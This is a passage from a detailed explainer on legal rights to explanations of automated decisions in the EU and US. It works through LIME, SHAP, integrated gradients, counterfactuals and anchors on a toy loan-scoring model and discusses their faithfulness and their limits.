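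Suppose the recruiter weighs the applicant's score of 2.3 against her CV and then rejects her. Under Article 86, the employer would have to explain how it used the score and what else affected the decision. Its wording does not guarantee her an explanation of the model's logic. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so she would still rely on the GDPR for a fully automated decision.

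It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, with the remedies, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, so read literally, the right seems to apply already. But the right depends on a system being "high-risk", and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also in Chapter III. If those rules have no effect until December 2027, the right cannot apply to any system before then. The literal reading fits the layout of the Act better, but an applicant who has another legal basis would be wise to use it too.

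The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the Dutch government warned in November 2025 that parts of the package would undermine core principles of data protection.

### Consumer credit in the EU

Loan applicants gained a more specific right on 20 November 2026, when member states had to start applying the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not based solely on that processing. The consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

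A directive works through national laws, so the exact wording differs by country. It also leaves out most mortgages and loans above €100,000.

### Credit refusals in the US

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must state the principal reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to know which agency supplied it.

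The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons a lender gives an applicant must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without saying whether the residence was too short.

The commentary also lets a lender choose whether to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose she received 20 points for income and 10 for her payment record. People who just passed averaged 27 and 14, while all applicants averaged 23 and 21. By the first method, her main problem is income, where she fell short by 7 points, compared with 4 for her payment record. By the second, it is her payment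 record, where she fell short by 11 points, compared with 3 for income. Both notices would be lawful and accurate, but she would draw different conclusions from them.

In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to confirm that these are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and lenders can no longer assume that it will enforce its earlier positions. But the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circular only interpreted, and withdrawing guidance does not change either.

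### Colorado and California

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaced the state's earlier AI law before that law took effect. From 1 January 2027, it covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision. According to Legal 500, the deployer must give the person a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The person can also ask to see certain personal data, correct mistakes, and have a meaningful human review, but the review is required only as far as it is commercially reasonable.

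The federal Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against Colorado's original law in April 2026. On 27 April the court approved an agreed order that limits what the state's attorney general can enforce, under either the old law or its replacement, without striking down the statute. The attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to suspend the law. The plaintiff can make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations, and the state was still holding a hearing on those regulations in late October. So the duties can begin on 1 January, but the attorney general may be unable to punish early violations.

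California's rules come from its privacy regulator and have the same starting date for systems already in use. They cover significant decisions about employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business must give notice before it uses the system and, on request, explain its logic and the outcome for that person. It can leave out trade secrets and, unlike in the EU, does not have to submit them to a regulator or judge first. People can also opt out of the automated decision, with some exceptions, including when the business offers a proper human appeal. Mondaq points out that the exception for hiring removes only the opt-out, so job applicants still get the notice and the explanation.

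California's rules don't apply to an employer whose recruiter understands the score, considers other information and has authority to overrule it. Colorado's rules still apply to that employer if the score materially influenced the recruiter's decision.

| Rule | Trigger | Content owed | Who owes it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in intelligible form | The organisation that controls the data, including a scoring company if others draw strongly on its score | 25 May 2018 |
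| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027, depending on the reading |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Explanation of the assessment, its logic and risks; human review | Lender | 20 November 2026, through national law |
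| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Credit refusal, automated or not | Specific principal reasons | Lender | In force since the 1970s |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision with an adverse outcome | Plain-language description of its role; access to data, correction and, where commercially reasonable, human review | Deployer | 1 January 2027, with enforcement limited for now |
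| California's privacy regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Notice before use; logic and outcome on request | The business that uses the technology | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |

### When the deployer cannot answer

Most of these duties fall on the organisation that made the decision, which often bought its software from someone else. An employer may see only a number, such as "2.3", on a screen. Relying on a supplier is a weak excuse, in Europe and elsewhere. Australia's new disclosure rules start on 10 December 2026, and under the regulator's guidance, organisations may remain responsible when they use a third party's system, according to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026).

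Under the SCHUFA judgment, the supplier of a score also owes an explanation when the score practically determines the recruiter's decision. The judgment is less helpful to applicants when the recruiter treats the score as one consideration among several.

Mondaq lists what a business can describe without fully understanding the model: the data it used, its policies, the model version, the controls on the system, how the model was validated and what human review is available. This may well satisfy Colorado's law, which requires a description of the technology's role. It probably falls short of the GDPR standard, because it doesn't tell the applicant why she scored 2.3. If the supplier lets the employer resubmit applications with altered details, the employer could find out what would have changed the result, but not whether the supplier had added information of its own to her file.

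Developers will have to give deployers limited help. In Colorado they must provide documentation on intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and appropriate human review, but this general information does not explain an individual score. Article 13 of the AI Act requires more, including, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output, but the Omnibus postponed this duty. If Article 86 already applies, deployers must give people explanations 16 months before developers must supply the information needed to produce them. Until then, an employer that wants to be able to answer the applicant has to secure that information in the contract before it buys the software.

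## How do the standard explanation methods work?

The laws on automated decisions describe what an explanation should convey, but mostly don't prescribe a technique. Researchers have proposed over a hundred techniques. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, reviewed 30 surveys of the field and found that about 82% of the techniques appeared in fewer than five. LIME, SHAP, Anchors and counterfactual tools are among the few that recur. Integrated gradients is the best-known method made specifically for neural networks. Papers published from 2016 to 2018 introduced these methods.

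### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three yes/no features: a stable job, no late payments and low debt. Each counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 60:

$\text{score} = 20 + 30 \times (\text{stable job} \times \text{no late payments}) + 20 \times \text{low debt}$

Because the formula multiplies the first two features, a stable job and a clean payment record earn 30 points together and nothing separately. There are only eight possible applicants:

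| Stable job | No late payments | Low debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 | Approve |

One applicant has a stable job and low debt, but has made late payments. Her values, in column order, are (1, 0, 1), so she scores 40 and the bank refuses her. The formula is short enough to understand without an explanation method, so the reader can compare each method's output with what the model does.

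### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin started from the idea that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply near a single case. LIME fits a simple formula to that neighbourhood, in four steps:

1. Describe the case in terms that people can read, such as which words a text contains or which patches an image contains.
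2. Create many variants of the case by changing random parts of it, and record the model's output for each.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear formula with only a few features to the weighted outputs, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula $g$ that minimises

$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$

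Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the original case, $z$ a variant, and $D$ a measure of distance, while $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and in the original paper it rules out formulas with more than $K$ features.

The smallest useful neighbourhood for the loan applicant contains her and the three people who each differ from her in one feature. Her score would stay at 40 without the stable job, rise to 70 with no late payments and fall to 20 with high debt. A linear formula fits these four points exactly, with slopes of 0 for a stable job, +30 for no late payments and +20 for low debt.

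The zero is correct for this applicant, since losing her job would not change her score. But the bank does take jobs into account, because someone with a clean record would lose 30 points if they lost their job. A wider neighbourhood includes such people. If all eight applicants count equally, the slopes become +15, +15 and +20, and the fitted formula gives our applicant 47.5 points instead of her actual 40. An intermediate width ($\sigma = 1$, with $D^2$ equal to the number of changed features) gives slopes of about +8, +22 and +20, and nothing about her refusal determines which width is right.

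The investigator also has to choose the number of variants, the number of features to report and the output to explain. If she explains the decision instead of the score, the narrow fit gives low debt a slope of zero too, because the bank would refuse this applicant at any level of debt. The readable description also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no list of image patches can explain.

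LIME needs only black-box access, and its running time depends on how long the model takes to process the variants. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants to explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from an image network took around ten minutes. Because LIME picks the variants at random, two runs can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME.

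Even a rough local fit can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

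### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's slopes describe how the score changes when features change, whereas Shapley values divide the difference between the applicant's score and a reference input's score among the features. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to share a group's gains among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other explanation methods all express a prediction as a sum with one number per feature. They proposed Shapley values as the standard choice for those numbers and named the result SHAP.

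The calculation starts with the reference input and replaces its values with the applicant's, one feature at a time. Each feature gets credit for the resulting change in score. Because the credit can depend on the order of replacement, the method averages each feature's credit over every possible order.

Take as reference (0, 1, 0), a person with no stable job, a clean record and high debt, who scores 20. Our applicant scores 20 points more. Three features allow six orders:

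| Order of replacement | Score at each stage | Stable job | No late payments | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, payments, debt | 20, 50, 20, 40 | +30 | −30 | +20 |
| Job, debt, payments | 20, 50, 70, 40 | +30 | −30 | +20 |
| Payments, job, debt | 20, 20, 20, 40 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Payments, debt, job | 20, 20, 40, 40 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Debt, job, payments | 20, 40, 70, 40 | +30 | −30 | +20 |
| Debt, payments, job | 20, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
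| Average | | +15 | −15 | +20 |

When the job comes before the late payments, it adds 30 points, which the late payments then remove. When the late payments come first, the clean record is already gone and the job adds nothing. Each case covers half of the orders, so the job averages +15 and the late payments average −15. The three attributions add up to 20, the full difference between the two people.

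The usual formula groups the orders by the set $S$ of features that have already changed when feature $i$ has its turn:

$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the score of a mixed case with the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For the stable job, the sum is ⅓ × 30 (no feature before it) + ⅙ × 0 (payments) + ⅙ × 30 (debt) + ⅓ × 0 (both), which is 15.

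Lundberg and Lee justify this formula with three properties. The attributions must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature missing from the case must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall (consistency). They prove that, among methods that assign one number per feature and add them up, only Shapley values have all three properties.

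But the proof applies only after someone has decided what a missing feature means, and that decision can change the result completely. For our applicant's payment record:

- Against (0, 0, 0), the attribution is 0, because that person has late payments too.
- Against (0, 1, 0), it is −15, as calculated above.
- Against (1, 1, 1), it is −30, because the payment record is the only difference between her and an approved applicant.

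The first two numbers explain why she scored 40 rather than 20, and the last explains why she scored 40 rather than 70. US lenders have similar freedom to choose a comparison group under Regulation B.

Analysts often compare a case with many past cases, and a simple version of SHAP averages the results. Suppose 60% of the bank's past applicants had a clean record and a stable job, 20% had a clean record but no stable job, and 20% had late payments. Our applicant's payment record would then get 0.6 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−15) + 0.2 × 0 = −21.

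This version treats the features as independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP differently, by averaging only over people who share the values already filled in, and present independence as a simplification. The choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose the bank also records home ownership, which its formula ignores. Half of its applicants have low debt, and they are also the only ones who own their homes. Neither fact is related to jobs or payments. With independent averages, low debt gets +10 and home ownership gets 0. With conditional averages, each gets +5, because knowing either fact reveals the other. Someone who wants to know whether the formula itself uses home ownership therefore needs the independent version. But that version requires scoring homeowners with high debt, and this bank has never had such an applicant.

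Exact Shapley values soon become expensive. With $M$ features there are $2^M$ combinations to score, which is 8 for the loan model but over a billion for 30 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the work by turning the problem into a regression like LIME's, with weights that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. A combination in which $s$ of the $M$ features have the applicant's values gets the weight

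$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$

With 15 features, a combination that takes just one value from the applicant weighs about 1,700 times as much as one that takes seven. In LIME, by contrast, weight falls with distance from the applicant. For the loan model and reference (0, 1, 0), the six mixed combinations get equal weights, and the regression returns +15, −15 and +20 again. With many features, analysts fit the regression to a sample of combinations, so the answer is approximate.

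A linear model with independent features needs no sampling, because each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The job applicant's attributions in the first section were calculated this way.

### Integrated gradients

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so replacing them one at a time in even a single order takes about 10,000 calls to the model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed a method for neural networks that needs less computation. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Software that trains neural networks already computes gradients.

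A gradient taken only at the case itself can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input made all the difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting at a reference input $x'$, moving in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and adding up the gradients along the way:

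$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$

For the loan, the line from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1) passes through points such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Half a stable job has no real meaning, but the formula still produces a score for it. The gradient for the job is 30 times the current value of the payment record, so it falls steadily from 30 to 0 and averages 15. The job rises by 1, so its attribution is +15. The gradient for the payment record rises from 0 to 30 and also averages 15, but the payment record falls by 1, so its attribution is −15. Low debt has a constant gradient of 20 and rises by 1, so its attribution is +20.

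These numbers match the Shapley values, but the two methods can disagree. One example is a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a reference of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole line between those two points, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

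Integrated gradients also depends on how the model treats inputs that never occur. Suppose the bank's programmer had squared the payment record in the formula. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so all eight possible applicants would get the same scores. The Shapley values would not change either, but the integrated gradients attributions would become +10, −10 and +20, because the formula would behave differently between 0 and 1.

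Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact answer, although their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs. With 20 steps, the loan attributions are +14.25, −15.75 and +20, which add up to 18.5 instead of 20. With 100 steps, the total is 19.7.

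The method requires gradients, which black-box access doesn't provide, so a bank that buys scores from a supplier can't use it. The user also has to choose a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A loan application has no obvious equivalent. Setting every value to zero describes an applicant with no stable job, late payments and high debt, which isn't neutral.

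The paper argues for the straight line on theoretical grounds. Any path from the reference to the input gives attributions that add up to the difference in output, but the paper claims that only the straight line always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the earlier paper's uniqueness claims. It offers four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. One set includes the requirements that attributions add up to the difference in output and that a feature with no effect on the output gets zero. The method now seems to have stronger theoretical support, but these results take the reference input as given.

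The method can also reveal odd behaviour in text models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that classifies questions by answer type, and found that the network associated the name "charles" with yes/no questions.

### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may have little use for attributions and want to know what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering that question without trying to convey the model's logic. In their example, a bank tells a man with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered him a loan if he had earned £45,000. Such an explanation keeps everything else about the person the same and ideally gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision.

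To find it, a program searches for the input $x'$ that solves

$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures the distance from the real case. The program starts from a random input and adjusts it to make the expression smaller. It then raises $\lambda$, which makes missing the target more costly, and repeats the process until the output is close enough to $y'$. Starting again from other random inputs helps to avoid poor solutions, and can produce several different explanations to offer. The optimiser that Wachter and colleagues used relies on gradients, so the bank or its supplier would normally have to run the search, even though the applicant learns nothing about the inside of the model.

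The loan model does not require such a search, because only one of the seven other possible applicants gets a loan. She differs from our applicant in a single feature, so the explanation is "If you had made no late payments, you would have scored 70 and the bank would have approved your loan."

Usually there are several candidates, and the measure of distance decides between them. The job applicant in the first section could have reached the cut-off with a shorter gap or with more skills. Which change is smaller depends on how many months count as much as one skill. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies:

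$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the median distance of people's values from the median value. The smallest change by this formula tends to involve only a few features, which keeps the explanation short. But the formula doesn't suit every yes/no feature. If more than half of the bank's applicants have a clean payment record, $\text{MAD}_k$ for that feature is zero and the formula divides by zero. The bank could count the changed features instead.

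Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to show how much the choice of distance measure matters. The network predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The researchers looked for changes that would have raised one white student's low prediction to an average one. With plain squared distance and his race kept fixed, their method raised his earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, although American averages normally stop at about 4. With the measure above, it left his grades unchanged and raised his exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

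For black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which shows that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students never changed race, although the same network made their predictions, so a counterfactual that leaves race alone is no evidence that race didn't matter.

The method also ignores causal links between factors. Our applicant might be able to avoid late payments only by borrowing more. She would then have a clean record but high debt, score 50 and be refused again. Wachter and colleagues defend the omission, arguing that a good causal model is hard to build and to explain to the public. They also see counterfactuals as a way to find errors in a person's data, where one entry can be wrong while the others are right. Our applicant, for example, would know to check her payment record first.

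Recent theory has shown that "what would have changed the outcome?" has several meanings. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish five types of counterfactual. A necessary reason is something present whose absence would change the decision, while a sufficient reason is something whose presence would change it. Global reasons apply to everyone who gets a particular decision, and local reasons to one case. Applying their definitions to the loan gives these results:

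| Type | Claim | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Everyone who gets this decision has this in common | None |
| Local necessary reason | Any change to this part of her application, and to nothing else, changes the decision | Late payments |
| Global sufficient reason | Everyone with these values gets a different decision | Stable job, clean record and low debt together |
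| Sceptical sufficient reason | Everyone with these values, all of them new to her, gets a different decision | None |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Giving her these new values, and changing nothing else, changes the decision | Clean record |

Nearly all existing tools produce credulous sufficient reasons, which are valid for the person who receives them but may not apply to anyone else. For example, a clean record can be a valid reason for our applicant's approval, but the bank will refuse a friend who has a clean record and no stable job.

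Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can have every desirable property. In particular, none can always produce an answer, mention only values that the person lacks, and guarantee a different decision for everyone who has those values. In the loan example, only a combination of values for all three features guarantees a different decision, and our applicant already has two of those values. Amgoud and Cooper infer from earlier research on the explanations people prefer that necessary reasons probably suit people better, because these reasons are shorter and cover every possible change at once.

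### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions are enough to keep a decision the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had also created LIME, proposed the method in *Anchors* (2018) because users can't tell how far from the original case a linear explanation still holds. An anchor's conditions define where it applies. Its precision is the share of similar cases meeting those conditions that get the same output, and its coverage is the share of cases that meet them. The user sets a minimum precision, which was 95% in the paper.

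The search begins with an empty rule that applies to everyone. The program tries adding each possible condition, estimates the precision of each new rule by sampling, keeps the best one, and repeats this until a rule passes the threshold. Suppose the program samples all eight kinds of loan applicant equally often. The empty rule "refuse" is right in seven cases out of eight, or 87.5%, which is below the threshold. Adding "has a stable job" or "has low debt" lowers the precision to 75%. Adding "has late payments" raises it to 100%, and the new rule covers half of all applicants, so the anchor is "if an applicant has late payments, the bank refuses." With a threshold of 85%, the search would have stopped at the empty rule, which gives no reason for the refusal.

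Using data from the Lending Club website, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a credit score of 649 or less was enough for their model to predict a bad loan. For applicants with somewhat higher scores, the anchor also included the size of the loan.

In theory, the best anchor is the one with the largest coverage. But coverage can take a lot of computation, so the standard software looks for the shortest rule instead, as *A Sea of Words* (2022) explains. The sampling is still slow, and in some settings one explanation can take several hours, Yu, Liu and Zhang report in *MAnchors* (2025). They store general rules from earlier cases and adapt them to new ones, which made the method 8.74 times as fast for Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters.

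### Different answers about one refusal

| Method | Question | Answer for the applicant | Main choices left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | How does the score respond to changes near her case? | Stable job 0, no late payments +30, low debt +20 (narrow fit) | Width of the neighbourhood, readable features, number of variants |
| SHAP | How much does each feature contribute to the difference from a reference? | +15, −15, +20 against (0, 1, 0) | Reference or set of past cases; independent or conditional averages |
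| Integrated gradients | How does that difference build up along a straight line? | +15, −15, +20 against (0, 1, 0) | Reference, number of steps |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that gets her the loan? | A clean payment record, for a score of 70 | Measure of distance, features that may change |
| Anchors | What is enough to keep the refusal in place? | Late payments | Required precision, cases to sample |

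LIME gives the payment record +30 and SHAP gives it −15 because they measure different things. LIME's number is what she would gain from a clean record, while SHAP's is her average loss from not having one, compared with a particular person who does. Similarly, her job gets 0 if the question is what would happen if she lost it, and +15 if the question is how she came to score more than someone who never had one.

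So a bank that gives "stable job: +15" as an explanation must also say that it compared her with a person who has a clean record, high debt and no stable job. It should probably also say why it chose that person, since a comparison with an approved applicant would have attributed the whole 30-point shortfall to her late payments.

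## Do these explanations describe what the model does?

The loan model in the previous section has only eight possible applicants, so anyone can check an explanation of it against the full table of scores. A neural network that reads photographs or CVs has no such table, so researchers have mostly tested faithfulness indirectly, by checking whether an explanation does something a faithful one could not, such as stay the same when the model changes.

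### Randomising the model

Explanations of image classifiers are usually saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels a method treats as important. Checking whether a map looks right, for example whether it highlights the bird in a photo of a bird, is a weak test. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a stricter one in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise birds, so a map that shows why the trained network classified a photo as a bird should change substantially as the weights are replaced.

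The maps from plain gradients changed when the network's layers were randomized, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, gave practically the same maps however many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

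With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible. This is partly because the formula multiplies each averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the same pixel in the reference input. If the reference is a black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of a bright object on a dark background survives.

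Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. For handwritten digits, the integrated gradients maps still traced the digit, and an analyst could have mistaken them for maps of a properly trained network.

A method that fails these tests is no use for finding faults in a model. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights, which is a much weaker property than faithfulness. The results also depend on the images used. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The original tests may therefore not be a good reason to prefer one method over the other.

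### Methods that disagree

If two methods give different explanations of the same output, at least one of them might be wrong. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

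The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$

Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to hold the same position in both lists. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One dataset contained 4,937 defendants, and the models predicted whether COMPAS, the risk program in the Loomis case, had rated each one high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

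The disagreement was worse for news articles, where every word is a feature. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the 11 most important words. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 people from universities and companies and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

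These figures don't measure how often the methods were wrong. LIME and SHAP gave the refused loan applicant's late payments opposite signs, and both were right, because they measure different things. But the interviewees used the methods as if they measured the same thing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That would remove the practical annoyance of conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two methods that both ignore the model's weights can agree perfectly.

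### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The paper proves that, for many models, such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

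The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output for the case $x$ and the average output for the reference inputs $X$:

$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

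Suppose a bank's model uses only the size of the loan. An applicant asks for €10,000 and scores 40, and the reference applicant asks for €2,000 and scores 20. With only one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at +20. But two very different models fit these facts:

- In model A, the score rises steadily with the size of the loan, by 2.5 points per €1,000.
- In model B, the score climbs to 44 at €8,000 and then falls by 2 points per €1,000.

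The applicant wants to know whether to ask for slightly more or slightly less. The answer is "more" under A and "less" under B, but she sees +20 either way. Any rule she uses to interpret that number therefore gives "less" with the same probability $h$ under both models. She is right with probability $1-h$ under A and $h$ under B. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the explanation and tossed a coin.

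In the general theorem, a user has to decide between two ways in which the model might behave near $x$. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each for the model on which the user does worst. For any complete and linear method,

$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$

"No better than guessing" means that a user can always reach equality without looking at the model, by tossing a coin (0.5 and 0.5) or always giving the same answer (0 and 1). The hard part of the proof is showing that a pair like A and B exists for any two behaviours and any attribution.

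That requires a class of models that includes functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. It also requires features with more than a few possible values and some reference inputs outside the range the user is asking about. The theorem therefore does not cover the yes/no loan model, nor does it cover linear models, whose attributions are reliable. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that attributions fail even for some very simple functions if the features are correlated, though attributions to groups of features can still work.

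The theorem is about the worst case, and real training might rarely produce a model like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied a feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded the model's response, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods based only on the model's behavior close to the case, including plain gradients and LIME, did much better on some of the tables but not on the images. The theorem therefore seems to describe a practical problem, at least when attributions are read as they were in these tests, with the sign as the direction of a feature's influence and the size as its degree.

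None of this makes +20 false. It is the correct difference between two applicants' scores, but she asked about something else.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem limits only people who have to rely on the attribution. Someone who can query the model can submit the same application twice, once with €9,500 and once with €10,500, and see which scores higher.

Bilodeau and colleagues show how many queries a similar question takes. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a small change to a feature, of at most $\delta$, ever moves the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. She tries $n$ random values in that range and answers "yes" if the output moves noticeably for any of them. If the feature has no effect there, she never raises a false alarm, so specificity is 1. If it does have an effect, she finds it with probability

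$\text{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$

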